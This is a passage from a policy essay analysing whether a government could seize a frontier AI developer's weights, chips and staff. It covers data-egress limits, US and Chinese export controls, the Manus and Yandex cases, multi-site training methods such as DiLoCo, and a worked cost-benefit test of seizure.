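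Hardware is not a serious obstacle to running Kimi K3. The model needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, which together have 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the model's file and some working space. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could rent that many. The cloud provider would see that the customer was running a large model, but would not necessarily know which one. Eight chips could support a team of engineers or hackers, though not millions of customers.

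The obstacle is much greater for training a successor. Chinese developers had their weights, code and staff when the United States restricted their access to overseas data centres in November 2026, but they still faced delays. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with its operations cited by VOA. The estimate comes from a single anonymous source, but it fits what other people in the industry say. The founder of an educational software company told the news agency AFP that chip restrictions had barely affected firms like his, because few of them train their own models and those that do need less powerful hardware, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

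A new version of a model does not always require training from the beginning. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of further training and changing part of its design. Its net improvement score on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they perform real users' tasks, rose from 0.9% to 5.1%, IT之家 reports. The holder of a copy could try something similar with fewer chips than the original training needed, but would still need a substantial cluster and people who knew how to use it. A second generation would be harder, because at some point the holder would have to train a new base model.

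Seizing the cluster gives a state an advantage over others who hold copies of the weights, but the advantage grows slowly. The seizure would not stop an intelligence service with a stolen copy from using the model the next day. A year later, if the state had kept enough of the researchers, it might have trained a better model while the service was still using the old one.

### Limiting what leaves the data centre

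Developers can make copying slower by restricting how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary controls of this kind. Weights are much larger than most things that employees or customers need to send out, so security systems can flag and block unusually large transfers. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic said it expected the limits eventually to be so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being noticed. Two terabytes take 44 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, and 18 and a half days at 10 megabits per second.

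A limit on total volume is stricter than a limit on speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. That is half a percent of a two-terabyte model. But a popular service has to send its customers far more text than that. At roughly four bytes per token, the 40 trillion tokens that the hosting company Fireworks processes each day come to 160 terabytes. Even if only a tenth of that were answers sent to customers, the daily output would be equal in size to eight copies of the two-terabyte model.

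The paper proposes using the fact that text compresses much better than weights. It also suggests that the most capable model could answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply. Customers might notice the difference in quality, and nobody has shown that a large commercial service could work this way.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), proposes keeping the most sensitive weights in secure areas with no connection to outside networks. Each area would be in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave the area. Staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a similar site for running finished models, with devices that let data through in only one direction. The report recommends such sites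 for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many ordinary uses.

All these limits would stop a hacker more reliably than they would stop the developer. A company's management can usually change its own rules, and it may have sent copies elsewhere before the government took an interest. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to control the limits itself, for example by putting inspectors in the data centre. China's state-owned carriers could also look for very large transfers abroad, but they could not easily tell encrypted weights from a customer's backup, and they could not detect a drive carried out in someone's luggage.

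A developer that adopts strict limits makes it easier for its own government to seize its weights. The company would have fewer copies, in known buildings, and officials could be more confident that they had found them all. Protecting the weights from foreign spies may therefore leave the developer with little bargaining power during a seizure.

Limits on outbound traffic make it especially hard to steal a checkpoint from which training can resume, since copying 28 terabytes at 100 megabits per second would take 26 days. But a rival with its own cluster may not need the checkpoint to train a successor. It could use the insights behind the model, which can leak without passing over the network. A later RAND report on protecting research secrets explains that, unlike weights, these insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation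 or a glimpse of a screen.

### Punishing the people who keep copies

A state can order people to hand over or delete their copies of the weights and threaten to punish anyone who keeps one. The threat would be credible to an engineer in Hangzhou whose family lives there, and to any company with assets in China. Most people would probably comply. But a single person who keeps a copy is enough to deny the state exclusive control, and the state cannot punish that person unless it finds out about the copy.

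How easily the state could detect a surviving copy depends on what its holder does with it. A drive in a cupboard leaves no trace, and a model running privately on a few rented chips leaves very little. Selling access would be easier to detect, because the seller would need customers and a way to take payments, and other developers might recognise the model from its answers. Secretly training a successor inside the country would be very difficult, because a large cluster is hard to hide. Punishment is therefore likely to work better against a rival domestic developer than against someone who only wants to use the model.

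The Swedish authorities tried prosecution as well as raids. In April 2009 a court sentenced four men connected with The Pirate Bay to a year in prison each, and one of them, Fredrik Neij, was still a fugitive when police in Thailand caught him in November 2014. The website outlasted the convictions because other people could run it. Foreign governments sometimes helped the Swedish authorities. After the 2006 raid, the site moved back to Sweden from the Netherlands within two weeks, reportedly because of pressure from the Dutch justice ministry. The Chinese government would be unlikely to get similar help from Washington with a copy of a Chinese model in the United States.

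Once a model has been published, too many people would have copies for a state to punish them all. China could enforce a ban quite effectively at home, at least against public services, because its regulations on generative AI are well developed and people must verify their identity to use the large online platforms. It could not enforce the ban abroad. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Any hackers who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them even if Beijing had closed DeepSeek the same day.

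## Hardware abroad and training spread over many sites

Chinese police have no authority to enter a data centre in Malaysia, so they could not seize chips there as they could in Shanghai. Several leading Chinese developers train models on machines in other countries. They went abroad mainly to get American chips, but foreign governments now control the land and electricity supply for part of their computing. A developer could also split one training run among several countries, so that no single government could seize all the hardware.

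### Where Chinese developers train abroad

American export controls created the demand for foreign data centres. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced Nvidia chips, but the rules did not clearly stop them from renting time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of these chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese owners. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stocked up on Nvidia chips in China before the controls tightened.

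Neither the Chinese government nor the developers publish how much of the developers' computing is abroad. ByteDance's spending plans give a rough idea of its own share. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, $6.8 billion of it outside China. ByteDance has a very large foreign business, so its share is probably higher than most.

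The Wall Street Journal reported the ByteDance and INF Tech deals described below, and the Financial Times reported the Tencent deal. For the Moonshot deal, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites The Information.

| Chinese company | Location | Owner of the machines | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Malaysia | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company | About 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, planned in March 2026 |
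| Tencent | Near Osaka, Japan | Datasection, a Japanese company | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips |
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | Indosat, an Indonesian telephone company | About 2,300 Blackwell chips |
| Moonshot | Indonesia | Not reported | A $150 million deal, abandoned in November 2026 |

Moonshot seems to depend on foreign sites more than most Chinese developers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company rents its training compute, prefers overseas providers, and could not make up the shortfall inside China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba are the heaviest users of overseas Nvidia chips and that other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic hardware.

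Alibaba also has its own cloud regions abroad. Some Chinese landlords have foreign sites, although the ownership of these sites can be hard to classify. GDS, a large data-centre company in Shanghai, moved its foreign business into DayOne, a separate Singapore-based company, and kept only a minority stake.

### What Beijing could still take from a rented site

Suppose a developer in Beijing trains a model in a rented data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and its engineers log in from Beijing. China's security services could tell those engineers to download the weights, which are a few terabytes, and then delete the copies in Malaysia. This might take an hour or two over a good connection, and the owner of the building might notice nothing except a large transfer. The Chinese government would then have the model, though it would need chips in China to run it.

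The weights of a model trained abroad may still be brought back to China. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of training data in their luggage. Their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and the engineers planned to train a model there and carry the weights home. If they did, police who searched the company's office in China would have found the weights there.

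Locating compute offshore therefore protects the hardware much better than the weights. To withhold the weights from the Chinese government, the developer would also need to have administrators and encryption keys abroad and revoke access for its own staff in China. There is no sign that Moonshot or Alibaba has tried to do this.

Beijing would lose access to the hardware, but the developer might too. If the developer stopped paying, the owner would rent the machines to someone else. The host government could also close the site or take control of it. The Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. A developer that moves its training to Malaysia puts the data centres it uses under the power of the Malaysian government instead of the Chinese one. The Malaysian government may be less interested in the model, but it also has less reason to protect the company.

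### Washington's hold on the same chips

The United States also has power over these sites because it controls exports of the chips inside them. On 19 November 2026 it brought in a rule on remote access. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. If a data centre already has the chips and later begins to provide that much computing power to such a company, its operator needs a licence too. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance",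 a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

That is far too few chips to train a leading model. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. A cluster just under the limit would need more than two years for a run of that size. The developer could not avoid the limit by renting 700 chips in each of ten buildings, since the rule adds together "linked data centers" that share a workload.

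Companies that already provide the service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the bureau will decide case by case, VOA reports. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed if someone else trains a model on the chips and then supplies it to a Chinese company. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Financial Times reported a week later that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries.

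The US government also claims that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. Its October 2023 rules restricted exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review, the bureau now says this always covered renting out the computing power. A data-centre owner in Johor might therefore worry about past contracts as well as future ones, and could drop a Chinese customer before being ordered to.

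The United States can do all this without sending anyone to Malaysia, because the owners need more chips, spare parts and access to American business. This works well for denying computing power to a Chinese developer, but Washington would still need the owner's help or a separate intelligence operation to get the weights. Moonshot has responded by looking for computing power in Europe, and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors, according to The Business Times. If it succeeds with Chinese chips, its training would move back to territory that Beijing controls.

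### Announcement 48

China proposed its own controls a month before the American rule. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence.

The entry that matters most for seizure covers the core technology of large models. It includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, the design of the model, and methods for faster training and inference. A company would need a licence to export these if the model met any one of three tests:

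- Its training used at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk compared existing models with these tests and found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October. The largest had reached about a fifth of that. Four Chinese models had at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The ranking test is much vaguer, because a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not say whose ranking counts. Officials could probably find a ranking that puts almost any well-known Chinese model in the top ten.

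The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal term for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists models trained on such data as a separate category. On that reading, which ChinaTalk shares, a developer could not avoid the three tests by choosing different data. Akin also notes a proposed ban on exporting models that companies train on "core data", the most sensitive class, and offer as services.

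Putting a restricted model on a server abroad would count as an export, but selling foreigners access to it through an app, website or programming interface would not, provided the company does not move the technology itself out of China. The ministry promises an easier procedure for some exports, under which companies would get a licence automatically and could go ahead once they had registered. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists the exports covered, including computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, joint research with foreign resources, and open-source releases. Models on a Chinese provider's own foreign cloud could qualify too, but a company that put its weights on rented foreign machines would have a weaker claim.

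Registration began immediately, and until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of the technology's Chinese owner. The ministry can add other cases. Exports under way on 16 October also need registration. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue for which the ministry had required registration while the new entries were still in draft. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to a social-media account of the state broadcaster quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

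The consultation closed on 15 November, and by early December there was no public sign that the ministries had adopted the new catalogue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls it a proposal. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, says the ministries will settle the scope after the comments. Law firms sometimes republish older briefings under a new date, so neither briefing is conclusive. The duty to register is already in force, but the licence requirement for the new entries depends on the catalogue being adopted.

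### Would the rules keep weights within reach?

The automatic licence for open-source releases would be very hard to explain if Beijing's main purpose were to keep the best weights inside China. The draft also exempts weights once they are public, and open-source releases went ahead within a week of the announcement, after DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. ChinaTalk reads several of the model controls as protection for intellectual property, and the ministry stresses misuse by hostile groups. A government with those concerns would want to know who receives closed models and be able to refuse some recipients.

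The draft would still help a government that later wanted to seize a model. Officials would have a list of the foreign sites and companies to which a developer had sent its weights, and they could ask for those copies first. Developers would also have a commercial reason to serve foreign customers from machines in China, to avoid the licence. The preference for Chinese-owned sites abroad has a similar effect. Beijing cannot raid Alibaba's data centre in Singapore, but it can give orders to Alibaba. It has much less influence over a Japanese or Indonesian landlord.

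American rules make those Chinese-owned sites hard to equip. The restrictions of October 2023 apply to any company with Chinese headquarters, even if it wants the chips for a site in Singapore. A Chinese developer must own the machines at a foreign site to get automatic approval from Beijing, but if it wants new Nvidia chips it usually has to use machines that someone else owns. It could equip its own foreign site with Huawei chips, but then it would have little reason to build abroad unless it needed foreign electricity or wanted to be near foreign customers.

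The rules also have a gap for models made outside China, because those models never have to leave the country. In answers reproduced by ITHome, the ministry says the central question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. If Moonshot trained a model in Indonesia, the weights would first exist there. Officials could argue that the code and design came from Beijing, so sending them to Indonesia was an export. That argument may be enough to control the company, but it would be less useful against a team that had also done its research abroad.

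Nobody can inspect every file that crosses the border, and ChinaTalk notes that exporters have to judge for themselves whether some transfers need to go on the form. The rules will therefore mostly affect companies that expect to keep doing business in China. An engineer leaving China for good is unlikely to register a drive he takes with him.

### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

The Manus case tested whether a company could escape the Chinese government's control by moving abroad. A team in China launched Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel, in March 2025. A few months later the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its Chinese staff. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more.

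The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, which leads China's security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The parties complied, although the company was headquartered in Singapore and the buyer was American.

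By October, Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). It had left China to become easier to sell to Americans, but it was now hiring heavily and reopening its Beijing office, which was moving some of its work back within reach of the Chinese police.

Beijing had legal arguments about where Manus had developed its technology, and the founders were within its reach, so it did not need to enter an office in Singapore. Meta may also have wanted to avoid a fight with a country whose companies buy a great deal of advertising on its platforms. Announcement 48 would give officials a more direct legal basis in future cases, because a foreign takeover of a company with listed technology would need an export licence. ChinaTalk concludes that moving the headquarters would no longer let a company escape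 Chinese jurisdiction. That is probably right about the law, but in practice escape will depend on whether the founders, their families or their money are still somewhere Beijing can reach.

Manus is only partial evidence about frontier developers. It built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it had no frontier weights to seize. Undoing the purchase also gave Beijing influence over the company but not exclusive control of its know-how, because Meta's staff had already had about four months to learn how Manus worked.

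### How Yandex divided in 2024

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, is an example of a technology company that split along a border. Nearly all of its business was in Russia, but its parent company was Dutch and its shares traded on the Nasdaq in New York. That arrangement stopped working after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares, many engineers emigrated, and the Kremlin did not want a foreign parent to control the country's main search engine.

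In February 2024 the parent agreed to sell the Russian business to a group of Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, then about $5.2 billion, and they completed the sale in July. The price reflected Moscow's requirement that sellers from countries it considered unfriendly accept a discount of at least half.

The buyers got the search engine, the taxi and shopping services, the brand, the Russian data centres and the company's language models. These businesses had brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue and employed about 95% of its staff. The Dutch parent kept four young businesses, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and online education. It also kept a data centre at Mäntsälä in Finland and about 1,300 employees, many of whom had left Russia. It renamed itself Nebius and began renting out AI chips. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17 billion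 to supply Microsoft with computing power.

Almost everything that depended on Russian users, buildings or licences stayed in Russia. The parent kept a building that was already abroad and people who had already moved, and these became very valuable once demand for AI computing rose. Software is harder to assign to one side because both can have a copy. Someone had also posted about 45 gigabytes of Yandex's source code online in January 2023, so neither side could have had exclusive access to all of it.

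The division was a negotiated sale, but the sellers had little choice about the buyer or the price because Moscow could block any deal it disliked. It took more than two years from the invasion, which gave people and projects time to move. A developer facing a sudden raid would have only what it had already placed abroad. The Finnish data centre reportedly had to run on diesel generators for a time in 2022 because nobody would sell electricity to a Russian-owned site.

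Moonshot would probably fare worse in such a division than Nebius did. It rents its foreign machines and its researchers are in China, so a foreign parent might be left with leased machines and no researchers to use them. ByteDance has large offices, data centres and thousands of engineers abroad, so its foreign business would have a better chance of building a competitive model.

### Why training needs fast links

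A developer could try to make seizure harder by spreading a single training run over several sites, so that losing one building would not end the run. This is difficult because the chips exchange so much data.

In the simplest form of large-scale training, several groups of chips each have a complete copy of the model. Each group processes a different batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results and update all the copies, which completes one step. A large run takes many thousands of steps, and each step normally lasts seconds.

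If a model has two trillion parameters and each proposed change takes two bytes, every group has to send about four terabytes per step. Chips in one building can do this over thousands of connections at once. A single line between two cities, running at 100 gigabits per second, would take 320 seconds. If the computing took 20 seconds, the chips would be working for 20 of every 340 seconds, or about 6% of the time.

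Developers also split each copy of the model across chips, because a model of this size does not fit on one. These chips exchange intermediate results many times within a single training step, so delays of a few hundredths of a second, which are normal between continents, would add up to an enormous slowdown. Developers therefore usually keep each complete copy at one site and exchange only the averaged changes over long distances.

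### Methods that synchronise rarely

In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it contacts the others. All the sites start from the same parameters, θ. After, say, 500 steps, site *i* has its own version, θᵢ, and sends the difference Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared parameters:

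θ(new) = θ + η × average(Δᵢ)

Here η sets the size of the update. The actual method also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. Every site then starts again from θ(new).

In the example above, 500 steps take 10,000 seconds of computing, followed by one exchange of 320 seconds, so the chips are busy about 97% of the time. The line that was far too slow for ordinary training is now fast enough, even without compression.

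The sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, so the average could be worse than a model trained in the normal way. Douillard and colleagues tested eight groups of chips that synchronised every 500 steps, and got results as good as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Their models had at most 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025), Charles and colleagues at Google later tested models of up to 10 billion parameters and found that the penalty for dividing the work became smaller as the models grew. Even the largest of these was 1/200 the size of a two-trillion-parameter model.

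These methods reduce the traffic between sites but leave the requirements inside each site almost unchanged, so a developer could spread a frontier run over ten large data centres but not over ten thousand homes. A two-trillion-parameter model takes up 28 terabytes in training, which would fill the memory of roughly 150 of Nvidia's B200 chips before they did any computation. A useful site would need thousands of these chips.

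### How large the distributed runs have been

The number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. We can use this estimate to compare training runs conducted over the public internet with frontier runs.

| Model | How its developer trained it | Parameters | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, late 2024 | Sites on three continents | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 |
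| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Volunteers' machines over the internet | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 |
| Largest Chinese models, October 2026 | Large clusters | Varies | 2 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Mostly one very large cluster | Not published | 5 × 10^26 |

The start-up Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and a group called Covenant AI organised the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B is one of the largest published training runs conducted over the internet, but it used about a fortieth of the computing of the largest Chinese models and a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that runs over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, the thousandfold gap would close in about five years. They may well not continue, because volunteers can add a few hundred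 chips much more easily than a few hundred thousand.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed, is easier to distribute than other parts of training. The machines that make the attempts need a fresh copy of the weights only occasionally, and they send back text, which takes little bandwidth. Prime Intellect used this approach in May 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on machines in several countries, starting from an open-weight model by Alibaba. A developer that lost its main cluster but still had a good base model could improve it this way.

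Large companies have spread much bigger runs over several sites, but they used their own sites and fast private connections. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres. Microsoft has linked its new site in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same job. Google DeepMind reported in April 2026 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Such companies spread their training mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity, not to hide it or to escape their government.

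### One government or several

If all the sites are in one country, spreading them out makes a raid more complicated, but the state would still win. The police would have to enter ten buildings at once instead of one. Sichuan's officials ordered 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining projects to close over a single weekend, and a frontier training run would probably have fewer sites than that. In China, the sites would also depend on state-owned carriers for the lines between them. Officials could cut those lines first, which would leave each site working alone on an increasingly outdated version of the model.

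Spreading a training run over several countries makes it harder for one government to stop. With a method such as DiLoCo, the remaining sites can continue if one disappears. If a run used five equal sites and China seized the one on its territory, the other four would have 80% of the computing power and a recent copy of the weights. The developer would need staff outside China who could manage the run, since Beijing could otherwise order engineers in China to switch off the other sites.

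The same arrangement makes it easier for governments to get a copy. In DiLoCo, every site has the complete model, so if a developer has sites in China, Malaysia, Japan, France and the United Arab Emirates, any of those five governments could get a copy by raiding the site in its country. That government could then use the model, but exclusive control would be nearly impossible.

A developer could instead give each site only part of the model. Pluralis Research, a start-up, is working on a version in which no participant has all the weights. A government that seized one site would then get a fragment that is unusable by itself. But the sites have to exchange intermediate results at every step, so the method needs either much faster links or very heavy compression, and nobody has publicly used it to train a model near the frontier. Running the complete model in one place would also require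 assembling all the weights first.

A foreign site protects a developer only as long as the governments involved disagree. Malaysia might refuse a request from Beijing but accept one from Washington because it needs American chips. If two governments both feared a model, they could agree to close the sites in their countries on the same day. The American rule on linked data centres already allows Washington to treat computing in several countries as one system.

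Some companies hope to put data centres in orbit, and the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Police cannot raid a satellite, but the country that registers it keeps jurisdiction over it under the Outer Space Treaty. That country's government could order the operator on the ground to switch the satellite off or send down the weights.

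## What a seizure would cost the state

A government that can seize a developer may still lose more than it gains by doing so. The developer's service would stop, foreign rivals would keep improving their models, some researchers would leave, and investors would worry that other companies could be seized. Some of these losses would be immediate while others would take years to appear, and many would fall on people who have no say in the decision.

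### Who pays, and when

A seizure would harm the model's customers first. If officials cut a site's network links to keep the weights from leaving, all customers served from that site would lose access to the model. The damage would be greater than the developer's revenue suggests, because a bank or factory that depends on the model can lose far more business than it pays in fees. In China the disruption may be moderate for most users, since several companies offer models of similar quality and some are free to download. It would be much greater if hospitals or the army had built the model into their systems.

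A seizure would also set back the state's AI developers relative to foreign competitors. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind the American frontier. If a seizure stopped the leading Chinese developer's research for three months, that company would be about ten months behind when it resumed, although other Chinese developers could continue their work.

Foreign customers might also leave. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China describes how Beijing is trying to win them. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and leading developers are running at heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees, which have an interest in saying so, see a plan to make foreign businesses dependent on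 Chinese AI, but the support is hard to explain unless Beijing cares about market share. A visible seizure would put some of that share at risk, because companies that already use the models might hesitate to build on the next version. The Cairo Review makes the same point about Washington, arguing that US interventions make Chinese open models more attractive to foreigners who want predictable access.

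Researchers who are already abroad can stay there. Police can stop others at the airport but can't keep a talented student from choosing a different field. No frontier developer has gone through a seizure, so there is no good estimate of how many people would leave or lose interest. Because the loss would consist largely of models that nobody built, officials would have trouble noticing it even afterwards.

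The fourth cost extends beyond the seized company. Suppose an investor wants an expected return of 20% a year and thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the state will take the company without compensation. The investment must then return about 26% in years without a seizure (1.20 / 0.95 = 1.26). Every developer that investors think is at risk of seizure would have to offer higher returns, so the total cost could exceed the value of the seized company. Dean Ball made this kind of argument when he warned about capital during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

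Beijing can replace some private money with its own. In The Wire China, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes a national AI fund that started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion) from the third phase of the state's semiconductor fund. Zhang thinks critics who point to corruption and waste in the earlier semiconductor funds overlook how much the government's methods have changed since.

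### A simple test

A government can compare these costs with the danger it hopes to remove. Let *p* be the chance that the firm acts against the state if it is not seized, for example by refusing a wartime order or helping an enemy, and let *L* be the loss if it does. Let *s* be the chance that a seizure succeeds and *C* the cost of the disruption.

If the government leaves the firm alone, its expected loss is *pL*. If it seizes the firm, it pays *C*, and with probability 1 − *s* the seizure fails and the danger remains, so its expected loss is *C* + (1 − *s*)*pL*. Seizure is the cheaper choice when

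*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

The figures below are invented to show how the test works. Money is in billions of dollars.

| | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seizure succeeds (*s*) | 80% | 60% |
| Chance that the firm turns on the state (*p*) | 1% | 20% |
| Loss if it does (*L*) | 500 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss avoided (*s* × *p* × *L*) | 4 | 120 |
| Cost of disruption (*C*) | 50 | 40 |
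| Cheaper choice | Leave the firm alone | Seize it |

The chance of success is lower in the crisis column because officials would be in a hurry and the firm would have had some warning. The disruption cost is also lower because many foreign customers and investors would already have left.

The result depends mostly on *p*, the chance that the firm turns on the government. With the other peacetime figures unchanged, seizure makes sense only if the government believes *p* is above 12.5%. In the crisis column the threshold is about 7%. Nobody can measure *p* well, and the security agency that estimates it does not pay for the lost investment if it exaggerates.

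Governments also have options between seizing a firm and leaving it alone. In the crisis column, seizure comes out 80 billion ahead of doing nothing. If pressure on the management would cost 10 billion and would remove the danger if it worked, it would be the better choice with more than a 45% chance of working, even though a seizure has a 60% chance. To justify a seizure, a government therefore needs reason to think that gentler methods would probably fail, as well as reason to fear the firm.

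The formula counts only the danger removed, so a state that wanted to use the model or the chips would have to add their value to the left-hand side. It also assumes that a failed seizure leaves *p* unchanged, but a botched raid could easily make a stubborn company hostile.

The test does little to restrain leaders who believe that a firm could overthrow them. Noah Smith's argument that a private superintelligence would in effect rule the world implies that *L* is enormous. If *L* were $100 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of betrayal would justify a seizure costing $50 billion, even in peacetime (0.8 × 0.001 × $100,000 billion = $80 billion). The same reasoning would justify seizing every developer with a comparable system, so a government that accepted it would need to be very sure that the technology was that powerful.

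### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon developed a theory, known as the obsolescing bargain, of when governments turn against companies they once courted. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) traces it to his 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay*. A multinational company starts with the advantage because it can invest elsewhere and has skills the host country lacks, so the government offers it good terms. Once the company has built its mine or refinery, it cannot take the investment away. Local firms meanwhile learn the business, and the government needs the company less. The government can then abandon the original terms by raising taxes, adding conditions and eventually expropriating the company.

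The theory fitted the nationalisations of mines and oil companies in the early 1970s well, but manufacturing much less well. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Kobrin found that bargaining power affected the outcomes, but did not steadily pass to the host government as it did in oil and mining. Power could shift to governments where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to an international business. Where the technology kept changing, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's position sometimes improved.

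Eden and colleagues describe similar results from India, where companies with more advanced technology kept their terms better between 1973 and 1985. The timing of nationalisations is also a difficulty for Vernon's theory. Thomas Andersson notes that nearly all countries stopped nationalising foreign subsidiaries within about five years from the mid-1970s, although by Vernon's reasoning they should have kept getting better at running the businesses themselves.

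An AI developer's data centre is a fixed asset that the state can take, and a local government that offered cheap land and electricity to attract it can become much less generous once the chips are running. But chips lose value quickly, and a developer stays at the frontier only if investors keep paying for new ones and researchers keep finding ways to use them. A government that seized the company after one good model would discourage the investors and researchers it needed to build the next one.

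Vernon was writing about foreign companies, but most Chinese developers are domestic. A multinational can build its next factory in another country and ask its home government for help. Moonshot's researchers live in China, and the government can forbid them to leave, as it reportedly did with two founders of Manus. The state can therefore keep the staff as well as the hardware, though it still depends on the staff's willingness to work well.

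Kobrin's findings suggest that developers would become more exposed to seizure if AI progress slowed, because the state could then run an existing system for years without needing new ideas. They might also become more exposed if progress sped up because models began improving themselves without human intervention. The Cairo Review essay refers to Anthropic's June 2026 warning that models are getting closer to doing this. A state with the weights and the chips would then need far fewer researchers, so seizing a developer would be much more like seizing a mine.

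### What oil nationalisations suggest

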